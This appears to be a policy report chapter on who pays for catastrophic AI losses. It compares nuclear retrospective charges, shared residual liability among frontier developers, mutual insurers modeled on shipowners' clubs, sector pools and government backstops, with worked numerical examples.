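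## Charging all developers after one of them causes a loss

Capital and insurance would cover only part of a very large AI loss. Other developers could cover the rest, owing nothing until an incident happened. American nuclear operators have had a duty of this kind since 1975, and insurers have a similar one when another insurer fails.

### How nuclear operators share a loss

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident would be compensated, and to encourage companies to build reactors despite their fear of enormous claims. At first, private insurance covered $60 million and the federal government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with one from the industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.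 By November 1982 the industry could cover the full $560 million, which effectively ended the government's obligation for large reactors.

Today each nuclear plant's owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, owners must pay an equal share of the excess for every large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025. These retrospective charges could raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors covered. A surcharge of up to 5% could bring the total, including the plant's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to provide more relief, but the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

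Suppose an accident at one plant causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company that owns ten reactors would owe about $474 million, however well it ran them. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the last of the money would arrive in the second year. The maximum charge would take almost seven years to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, notes that the yearly limit protects reactor owners but could delay payments to victims.

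No accident has yet triggered the retrospective charge, so there is no evidence of how well it would work. Between 1957 and 2018, insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses over 243 reported incidents. The largest was Three Mile Island, at about $71 million ($42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses). Insurers advanced living costs to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003. The plant's own insurance covered all of these costs.

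A much larger accident could use up both layers. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues put total damage above $200 billion. The liability limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call such limits a subsidy because they spare operators part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all.

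### When an insurer fails

When an insurer becomes insolvent, a state insurance guaranty association pays claims from the insurer's customers up to a legal limit and charges the surviving member insurers. Insurers generally have to join the association in each state where they sell the kinds of policy it protects. The charges are usually proportional to the premiums each insurer collects, whereas Price-Anderson charges all large reactors equally.

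These associations face a more predictable risk than AI developers would. Insurance policies state how much they cover, and regulators already examine insurers' accounts. A failed AI developer could leave claims from people who never bought anything from it, and no policy limit would cap those claims.

### Who would pay for an AI developer

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modeled shared residual liability on guaranty associations in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Under this scheme, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest.

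A law would need to define which developers are members, perhaps by using the thresholds in the licensing plans. A developer below the threshold would owe nothing, but the law would also need to specify who pays if that developer causes a disaster. Under Price-Anderson, reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the retrospective scheme, and the government covers damage above their required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Foreign developers would be harder to include, because an American court might be unable to collect from them.

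The simplest trigger is exhaustion, where the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. This limits moral hazard, because the developer has to lose everything first. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could stop important safety work, or let less careful companies acquire the developer's staff and technology. The law could instead set the threshold at a fixed sum or a percentage of the developer's capacity to pay, or let a public authority decide. To limit the extra moral hazard, the other developers' payments could be loans to the responsible developer. That developer could also lose access to government grants and some legal protections.

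Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. A formula could approximate this from the developer's training compute, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, uses financial and risk measures to set banks' charges. A simple version might average a developer's shares of the group's compute and revenue, so a developer with 50% of the compute and 30% of the revenue would have a weight of 40%.

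### Dividing a $100 billion loss

Let D be the damage, P the amount the responsible developer pays, wᵢ another developer's weight, and W the total weight of all the other developers. Developer i owes

Sᵢ = (wᵢ ÷ W) × (D − P).

Suppose the damage is $100 billion and the responsible developer can pay only $30 billion. Four other developers split the remaining $70 billion by weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but the one with the 10% weight can pay only $3 billion of the $7 billion it owes. If the law divides the missing $4 billion among the other three by weight, they pay 40/90, 30/90 and 20/90 of it.

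| Developer | Weight | First charge ($ billion) | Share of the missing $4 billion ($ billion) | Total paid ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 28 | 1.78 | 29.78 |
| B | 30% | 21 | 1.33 | 22.33 |
| C | 20% | 14 | 0.89 | 14.89 |
| D | 10% | 7 | 0 | 3.00 |

The victims receive the full $100 billion, but Developer D goes bankrupt over an accident it didn't cause. Developer A pays an extra $1.78 billion because D was short of money. Members would therefore have to watch one another's finances as well as their safety.

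Insurance would reduce the charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) treats $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could provide. If the responsible developer also had that much cover, the other four would owe $50 billion instead of $70 billion.

Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers who had to cover the whole excess could not calculate their maximum charge before an incident. If an incident cost as much as COVID-19, an estimated $16 trillion, even Developer D would owe about $1.6 trillion. A cap on each developer's share would make the maximum predictable.

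### Why rivals might watch one another

Shared liability could change the decision about the earlier precaution, which costs $200 million a year and halves the 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. A developer with $30 billion to lose would decline it, because it would save that developer only $150 million a year. But if the other developers had to cover the remaining $70 billion, the precaution would save them 0.5% of that, or $350 million a year. They would have reason to press for it, or even to pay the $50 million shortfall themselves.

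Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They might also share alignment tools, which detect and constrain dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Developers now have little financial reason to make such tools, which are hard to profit from because competitors can copy them. Under shared liability, a developer would benefit when a competitor copied its tool, because the competitor would be less likely to cause a loss that the developer had to help pay for. Developers could also insure one another through a mutual.

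Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. He would let developers choose their own methods because they know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

That knowledge is mostly about developers' own systems, though. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for others to verify their claims. Effective monitoring might require access to unreleased models and training methods, which developers have good reason to hide from competitors. An independent examiner could inspect each company and report serious problems to the group without revealing trade secrets. But sharing liability would not by itself give anyone the right to inspect companies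 or stop a careless developer.

Even with access, each developer might leave the work to the others. Suppose it costs $150 million a year to make sure the developer in the example takes its precaution. Developer A would save only $140 million in expected charges, and the others would save less, so none of them would pay for this alone. If they divided the cost by weight, the four would pay $60 million, $45 million, $30 million and $15 million, and each would save more than it paid. A compulsory inspection fee would therefore be more dependable than waiting for one developer to volunteer.

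Trout gives another reason for developers to share information, called the unilateralist's curse. Even if every developer means well, the more developers act independently, the more likely one is to release something dangerous by mistake. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Shared liability would give the others a financial reason to warn a developer, but they could do so only if they knew about the model before its release.

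Rivals might also have a reason to hide failures. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and evidence of poor practices at both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners, worried about further damage to the industry's reputation, pressed the two sides to settle. Shared residual liability would add a direct financial motive. Every $10 billion taken off an award would save Developer A $4 billion, so Developer A might help the responsible developer fight the victims' claims. A law could counter this by requiring developers to report incidents publicly and by protecting employees who disclose them.

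### What the nuclear experience suggests

Trout doubts that shared residual liability would be enough to make developers cooperate. Price-Anderson's 1975 charge was similar, yet nuclear operators did not form a mutual insurer or an effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. He thinks a requirement to buy insurance would work better if it encouraged developers to join a mutual and pay premiums in advance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in that solution, though the company did not fund the research.

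The 1975 charge was also too small to be a good test. In 1982, the charges on 80 reactors plus about $160 million of ordinary insurance added up to the old $560 million limit, which implies a charge of about $5 million per reactor. In the AI example, Developer A would owe almost $30 billion, so it would have far more reason to watch its rivals than a nuclear operator had in the 1970s. However, competition between AI developers could make cooperation harder.

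Writers disagree about why nuclear operators began to police one another. On a personal blog, aashishreddy attributes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body, partly to operators realising that they might have to pay for others' negligence. But the retrospective charge had existed for about four years before the Three Mile Island accident, which never triggered it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to operators' large uninsured losses at their own plants. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, far more than the compensation paid to the public. Trout emphasises the threat to the industry's shared reputation. These two explanations fit the timing better than the retrospective charge does.

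### When victims cannot win in court

Other developers would owe money only after a court, or some other process, found one developer liable. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

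If victims had only a one-in-four chance of proving liability, the precaution in the earlier example would save the responsible developer $37.5 million a year and its rivals $87.5 million. Their combined saving of $125 million would be less than the $200 million the precaution costs, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it. Friedman accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. Price-Anderson avoids much of the problem by making reactor owners waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

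### When everyone is short of money

An AI disaster could make every developer poorer just when the charge came due. Customers might leave, investors might sell their shares, and governments might suspend similar models. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, so an operator facing a retrospective charge then would have had little nuclear income to pay it.

If the four other developers in the example could pay only $20 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $3 billion, victims would be left $22 billion short. Collecting every available dollar could also bankrupt all five companies. Spreading payments over seven years would reduce Developer A's bill to about $4.3 billion a year, but victims would have to wait for their money unless a bank or the government advanced it.

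The government might also rescue developers it considered important to the economy or national security. If developers expected a rescue, they would have less reason to prevent one another's accidents. Trout calls this charity hazard, but notes that a disaster could instead provoke strict regulation, which would make a rescue less likely. A government would struggle to enforce a charge large enough to bankrupt the whole industry. A smaller charge spread over several years would be more credible, though it would leave more of the loss uncovered.

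### Charging a careful developer

A careful developer could reasonably object to paying for a competitor's negligence, especially if the competitor had gained customers by spending less on safety. Friedman replies that safer developers would owe less. But a formula based on compute and revenue would not necessarily charge them less. If Developer B spent more on safety while its compute and revenue stayed the same, it would still owe $21 billion before any reallocation. If its reputation for safety attracted customers, its revenue would grow and its share would rise.

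Independent assessments could help correct this. If a good assessment halved Developer B's weight from 30 to 15, the total weight would fall from 100 to 85, and B would owe about $12.4 billion instead of $21 billion. The other three would pay the difference. The reduction would reward care only to the extent that the assessment could measure it, and it would give developers another reason to influence the result.

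Other proposals would also charge companies that did nothing wrong. *Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) discusses a rule under which robot manufacturers would pay for accident losses when neither the operator nor the victim had been negligent, even if the robot had no defect. But an AI developer has much less control over a competitor's model than a manufacturer has over the safety of its own robots.

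Friedman's answer to the moral hazard objection also applies to fairness. Today, if the responsible developer cannot pay, the public bears the uncovered loss. Other developers are better placed than most victims to press for safer practices, and they profit from the same industry. This is a reasonable argument for making them contribute, but it would be stronger if the law also gave them a way to have a dangerous competitor inspected and stopped.

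## Mutual insurers and funds paid for in advance

Under residual liability, developers would pay after a disaster, when they might be least able to. A mutual insurer collects contributions every year, so at least some of the money is available before anyone claims it. Shipowners have insured one another this way since 1855, and several proposals would have AI companies do the same.

### How a mutual works

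A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so these members keep any surplus and make up any shortfall. Each member therefore has money at stake in how carefully the others behave.

Suppose five frontier developers form a mutual and contribute an average of $400 million a year each. Inspectors examine each developer's testing, security and finances before it joins and every year afterward. A developer pays $500 million if they rate its risk 25% above average, and $300 million if they rate it 25% below. Moving from the higher rating to the lower would save a developer $200 million a year, just enough to pay for the $200 million precaution in the earlier examples.

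In a bad year, the mutual can make an extra call on its members. If claims reach $3 billion, contributions total $2 billion and there are no reserves, the members owe another $1 billion. If they split it in proportion to their contributions, the developer that paid $500 million owes $250 million more. The mutual also has to keep charging former members for the years they belonged, or a developer could avoid the extra call by resigning as soon as a rival had an accident.

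Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard, according to Trout. They can monitor a customer's behaviour, make cover conditional on safety standards, or require the customer to pay the first part of each loss. They can also refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms, for instance through gross negligence. Trout considers insurance good for safety only if these measures outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages, which can grow with the amount of cover.

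Refusing to pay a claim is a poor way to penalize a negligent member when the victims are outsiders, because the victims lose the money too. The mutual could instead pay the victims and recover the cost from the member.

Expulsion is the most severe penalty, but it only works if the company can't easily operate without cover. A small mutual might also hesitate to expel a member. A mutual with five equal members would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one, although it would no longer have to pay for that member's future accidents.

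### Shipowners' clubs

The main precedent is shipping's protection and indemnity clubs. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) recounts their history. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 exposed shipowners to new claims over crew injuries, passenger safety and damage to other people's property. Marine insurers did not want to cover these claims, which were large and hard to price, so shipowners founded their own club in 1855. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

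Shipowners sit on each club's board and set its strategy. Professional managers assess risks and advise members on preventing losses. Members have to meet safety standards, train their crews and follow environmental rules. If a member doesn't, the club can charge it more or decline to cover it.

A club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and all twelve clubs share the cost above that. They also jointly buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and in 2025–26 this extended cover for a single claim to $3.1 billion. The clubs have agreed to share larger claims, known as overspill, up to about $9 billion. If an accident cost $4 billion, the shipowner's club would pay $10 million, the shared pool and the reinsurers would pay $3.09 billion, and the clubs would share the remaining $900 million under the overspill agreement.

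Losing this insurance can shut a tanker out of most major oil ports, as the sanctions on Iranian oil showed. Losing cover can also close a route. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and CSIS reports that the strait then became too great an economic risk for shipowners, even if they could find willing crews. But the withdrawal affected careful and careless owners alike, so it gave no owner a reason to run a safer ship.

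The clubs insure thousands of ships. An AI mutual would be much less able to spread its losses, because it would have only a few members and one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The clubs' experience also gives little reason to expect a mutual to cover the largest AI losses. After 170 years, nearly the whole shipping industry has arranged to cover about $9 billion, less than a tenth of the $100 billion AI loss in the earlier examples.

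### A mutual for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards for frontier AI companies, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. All three have a commercial interest in the idea. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Trout was a research fellow there when he published *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* in January 2026.

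They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risk. Most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Members of a mutual would have more reason to find out, because they would help pay if the same thing happened again. After an incident, the mutual could send engineers to investigate, then change its standards and members' contributions.

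A developer might still hide embarrassing details from its competitors, or fear that victims would use the findings in court. American aviation has a partial answer in a national reporting system that, according to CSIS, removes names from reports and gives people who file them some protection from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. Removing names would help an AI mutual less, because with only five members the others could probably guess which company had filed a report, so legal protection would matter more.

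Insurers have also pooled money for safety research. When electricity created new fire hazards, they funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the risks, write standards and certify products, according to Trout and colleagues. They also set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. A mutual of AI developers could likewise split the cost of research that no member would pay for alone.

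Trout's academic paper proposes that lawmakers require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, because he thinks developers are unlikely to form a mutual insurer by themselves. He prefers this "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate to a broad one because customers and competition already give companies some reason to prevent smaller accidents and product failures. Ideally, he would have a single specialised mutual provide the cover.

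The mandate would encourage developers to form or join a mutual but would not require it. If no other insurer sold the required cover, though, a developer that the mutual rejected would have no legal way to operate. Whether it stopped deploying models would depend on the penalty for being uninsured. If the fine were $50 million a year and membership cost $400 million, a developer might pay the fine instead of joining.

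### Insurers owned by one developer

Trout would also bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. In his model, insurance improves safety only when the insurer has better incentives than its customer. A captive shares its parent's finances and management, so it has no independent reason to demand more care.

A captive insurer mostly moves money within one company, so raising its premium would do little to encourage care. If the developer's managers thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, they would probably use the same estimate to set the premium.

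If a mandate allowed captives, they could easily become the usual way to satisfy it. Each developer might then set up its own and avoid outside inspection, and no mutual would form. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS.

The objection is weaker when a captive passes most of its risk to outside reinsurers, since they would judge the risk with their own money at stake. The objection does not apply to an insurer that several companies jointly own to share losses. The shipping clubs have a captive reinsurer, Hydra, which gives them extra capacity and steadier premiums.

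### Pools for smaller losses

Afroze would set up separate pools for financial services, healthcare and human resources to cover harm from AI agents, such as a hiring system that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. Both the companies that sell these systems and those that use them would contribute.

Membership would be compulsory above set thresholds because, Afroze argues, mainly the riskiest companies would join if it were voluntary. Her examples of those who would have to join are an organisation that uses AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year and a vendor whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications. Members would pay more if their systems affected more people, and less if they had good safety practices. The formula would be public, so a company could work out how much it would save by, for example, auditing its systems for bias.

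Victims would claim directly from the pool and would not have to prove fault. For some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, the pool could pay fixed sums based on the job's seniority and location. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member that had broken the pool's rules or acted negligently. Victims would probably receive money faster than through a lawsuit, but fixed sums would be too small for some and too large for others.

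A pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its safety problems. Since large users would be legally required to belong to a pool, losing cover should in principle stop them from using the systems. Lawmakers would need to make that explicit, because if a suspended company could keep operating, anyone it then harmed would have no pool to claim from.

Under Afroze's design, each pool would pay up to $50 million for an incident, and all the pools would share the next $450 million. Reinsurance would cover anything above $500 million. If a medical AI system caused $300 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay $50 million and the pools would jointly pay the other $250 million. In a $100 billion disaster, the pools would provide only $500 million, leaving $99.5 billion to reinsurers. The design is much better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes caused by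 frontier AI.

In the working paper *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) also proposes an industry-run pool, which would absorb recurring losses that were not catastrophic. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and the federal government would back reinsurance for extreme events. The proposal draws on public support for crops, flood insurance and nuclear power. Stetler wants to avoid a licensing system that tries to predict which models are dangerous.

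Under Stetler's plan, developers would share the smaller losses and the government would cover the extreme ones. Developers would therefore have little financial reason to prevent one another's catastrophes unless the government charged them for that cover. The shipping clubs, by contrast, pay small claims separately and share the large ones, so a shipowner has reason to worry about a disaster on someone else's ship.

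### Private money first, then government money

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* appears on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, but AIUC staff led the work. More than 30 people contributed, including some from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. They think insurers could offer AI insurance policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry worked together on incident data, safety standards and methods for estimating losses.

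The blueprint presents its mutual for catastrophic losses as only one possible tool, along with government support. It does not make joining the mutual a legal requirement or a condition of deployment.

CSIS takes its main figures from the blueprint. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry-funded pool would cover the next low tens of billions, and the federal government would cover anything above that. Developers would not need to join a mutual before releasing a model, but Congress would probably have to require contributions to the pool, since any developer would prefer its rivals to fund it.

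CSIS proposes that Congress prepare this backstop in stages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first build a database of AI incidents, and state insurance regulators would map which losses companies can't insure. That information would help Congress decide whether a backstop was needed and how large it should be. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the CSIS report, which also recommends licensing organisations to carry out such checks.

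| Design | Is joining compulsory? | Does deployment depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate for major developers | Insurance is compulsory, and the law encourages a mutual | Depends on the penalty for having no cover |
| Afroze's sector pools | Yes, above set levels of use | In principle, if the law stops suspended members from operating |
| Stetler's three tiers | Private insurance is compulsory for frontier developers | No licence, but there is a legal duty to insure |
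| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | No | No |
| CSIS's staged backstop | No duty to join a mutual, but the industry funds a pool | No |

### Paying for a $100 billion loss

A mutual with five members paying an average of $400 million a year collects $2 billion annually. Ignoring interest and running costs, after five years without claims it holds

5 members × $400 million × 5 years = $10 billion.

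AIUC's researchers estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The fund would cover a tenth of that. They put the wider economic damage in the trillions if insurers withdrew cover and customers and investors turned away from AI. A liability fund would not pay for most of those losses.

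At the same rate, the fund would need 50 years to reach $100 billion, or about 28 years if it earned 4% interest. An accident could easily happen sooner. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 22% chance of at least one within five years. If a disaster happened in the first year, the fund would hold no more than $2 billion.

After five years, the mutual would still need another $90 billion. If it relied only on extra calls and the responsible developer were bankrupt, the other four members would owe $22.5 billion each. That is about 56 times an average member's annual payment, and it might bankrupt some of them. A limit of $5 billion each would be easier to enforce but would raise only $20 billion.

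Reinsurance alone is also unlikely to be enough. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could provide at most $20 billion, and the AI policies now on sale have far lower limits. Even that much reinsurance would be expensive. With five developers each facing a 1% yearly risk, the expected payout would be about $1 billion a year, half of what the mutual collected. Members would have to contribute more, or the fund would grow more slowly. Catastrophe bonds would add little at first, since AI Frontiers expects the market to start at no more than $500 million.

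| Source of money | Needed if it had to fill the gap alone ($ billion) | Possible share in a combined plan ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The mutual's fund after five years | Already holds 10 | 10 |
| Reinsurance | 90 | 20 |
| Extra calls on the other four members | 90 | 20 |
| Government | 90 | 50 |
| Total, including the fund | 100 | 100 |

The government would provide half the money even if the reinsurance market grew to Trout's limit and every surviving member paid its call. Its share under CSIS's plan would be similar or larger. If "low tens of billions" meant $30 billion, private insurance and the industry pool would provide $30.5 billion, and the government would provide $69.5 billion.

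### The dispute over a government backstop

The main argument for a backstop is that insurers may refuse to sell cover without one. In 1992 and 1993, Provisional IRA bombings in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The British government then helped set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer, to keep central London insurable. The United States created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Some industry officials now want similar federal support for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times.

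Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI market to develop without special help, as it did for cyberattacks. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and a few insurers now sell AI cover without federal support. CSIS replies that if the scholars are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But developers may take more risk once they know the backstop is there, even in years when the government pays no claims.

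The guarantee's value can also be estimated. In the combined plan, the government covers the last $50 billion of a loss. If each of the five developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss that large, the guarantee's expected cost is about $2.5 billion a year, more than the five pay into the mutual. If the government charged nothing for it, taxpayers would be subsidizing the industry by that amount each year, though no spending would appear until a disaster.

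A free guarantee could also make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. The $200 million precaution in the earlier examples reduces expected harm by $500 million a year. In the version of the CSIS plan with a $30 billion pool, private insurers and developers would bear only $30.5 billion of the loss, so the precaution would save them about $153 million a year between them, less than it costs. The government would save the other $347 million. If the government charged a premium equal to its expected loss and reduced that premium when a developer took the precaution, private payers would again have reason to pay for the precaution.

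CSIS's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the American terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear industry's arrangement, in which federal money comes after operators' own insurance and shared charges. This keeps some private money at risk, but it does not charge for the government's share. A free guarantee for losses above $30.5 billion would still weaken the case for precaution, even if developers were strictly required to pay the first $30.5 billion.

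Trout's proposed fee for each large training run would charge developers for government cover, but the right amount is hard to set. If experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the fee would cover only a tenth of the expected cost. An overestimate would make developers pay too much and might push some abroad. A government could reduce the damage from a wrong estimate by treating part of its payout as a loan to be repaid by developers. Four surviving developers could repay $50 billion over 20 years at $625 million a year each, before interest. This would leave more of the cost with the industry, but only if the developers stayed in business.

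Developers could receive a subsidy even if the government refused to create a backstop. If they expected a government rescue after a disaster, they would have a free guarantee without any safety conditions. An explicit promise with a fee and a limit could be better than that, but it would be worse than no promise if the government would otherwise have let the developers fail.

Congress would also need to specify which disasters qualify. A reactor accident happens at a known site under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. CSIS wants the law to define the kinds of model failure covered, the total loss required and the official who certifies it. Vague wording could delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied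 to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

Waiting for better incident data, as CSIS recommends, would make the backstop easier to price, but it would leave victims least protected in the early years, when the industry's own fund would be smallest. Congress could instead begin with a small, temporary guarantee at a deliberately high price, then adjust its size and price as the fund grew and the evidence improved.

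## Whether gates and shared losses reduce incidents

A mutual or a government backstop determines who pays after an AI accident, but it is harder to say whether sharing the cost also makes accidents rarer. Members of a shared fund have a reason to monitor one another and insist on high standards, but they also have a reason to be less careful themselves, since the others will pay part of their losses.

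### How sharing changes a developer's decision

The precaution in the earlier examples costs $200 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, so it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole loss would take the precaution. If that developer joins a pool in which five members split every loss equally, it pays only a fifth of the losses from its own accidents. The precaution then saves it an expected $100 million a year, less than the $200 million cost, so it declines, even though the other four members would save $400 million a year between them.

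Let c be the yearly cost of the precaution, p − q the fall in the yearly chance of harm, and H the harm. Let s be the share of its own losses that a member still bears, and m the share of the other members' saving that the pool passes back to it. The member will take the precaution when

c ≤ (p − q) × H × [s + m(1 − s)].

In the example s is 0.2, so m must be at least 0.25. The pool would have to make the precaution worth another $100 million to the member, either by cutting the member's contribution or by threatening a penalty. It could do this only if its inspectors could tell whether the member had taken the precaution. If they couldn't, m would be zero, and joining the pool would make the member less careful.

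Residual liability has less of this problem, because the responsible developer's own money is still spent first. Equal sharing is most dangerous when that developer could have paid for the whole loss itself, because its share then falls to a fifth. The largest AI developers are now closer to that position than to the judgment-proof start-up in the standard argument. They may still take too little care, but for other reasons, such as competing for customers or underestimating the danger.

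### Trout's conditions

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where companies were taking too little care beforehand, because otherwise insurers have nothing to correct. Even then, whether insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

Insurers make little effort to change how individual consumers behave, since inspecting each one would cost more than it saved. Monitoring can work even on individuals when it is cheap. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor their driving, and those who did became 30% safer once monitored. Large companies are worth inspecting and can supply better records. Frontier developers are worth monitoring because there are only a few of them and each would need a very large policy. People in the industry told Trout that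 policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

To reduce incidents, an insurer has to connect them with the behaviour that caused them, which is harder for some risks than others. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer prevent that exposure. Deliberate misuse is also hard for insurers to reduce, because criminals adapt to whatever protections insurers require. AI incidents could involve either delayed claims or deliberate misuse.

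Studies of pollution insurance suggest that its effect also depends on the size of the accident. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance sometimes made companies less careful or at best helped a little. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it appears to have reduced harm. This supports Trout's case for insuring rare disasters, but an insurer of five AI developers would have nothing like the data that lets an insurer of many similar tanks learn which ones leak.

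Trout's third condition favours mutuals and specialists. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the engineers find. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel of oil that doesn't fall when a company takes more care. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation, and that condition would also apply to an AI fund that charged every developer the same rate.

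Trout prefers one insurer to several competing ones, and cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that a monopoly invests more in preventing losses. But a monopoly could also keep standards low where victims have to prove negligence. Courts tend to compare a company with the usual practice in its industry, so a company doesn't look negligent if the others do no better. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

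Trout proposes compulsory policies with limits of about $2 billion or more. From his conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and to mostly refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. If developers did not form a mutual, the government could make insurers join a pool, called a joint underwriting association, to cover the developers. Trout expects such a pool to charge higher premiums and do somewhat less to prevent incidents.

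Even a $2 billion policy would give the insurer only a small stake in a $100 billion disaster. If the developer took the precaution, the insurer's expected payout would fall by 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million a year. A discount of that size would not persuade the developer to spend $200 million. The insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that didn't take the precaution, but that would put little pressure on the developer unless an entry gate barred the uninsured.

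### The case against relying on insurers

The main evidence for doubting that gates and shared losses reduce incidents comes from cyber insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to improve security. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so they gave no discount for better security.

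Part of the trouble was that insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge their customers. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving some old accounts without it. Insurers that asked for a closer inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, caught insurers unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

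Insurers could also reduce claims more cheaply by supplying lawyers than by preventing attacks. The lawyers oversaw the investigation after a breach and sometimes kept findings out of the record so that victims could not use them in court. As a result, insurers often didn't know which protections were in place when an attack succeeded. Trout agrees that this happened and that it made future harm more likely. He would respond with disclosure rules and with liability that does not depend on proving negligence, so that lawyers have less to dispute.

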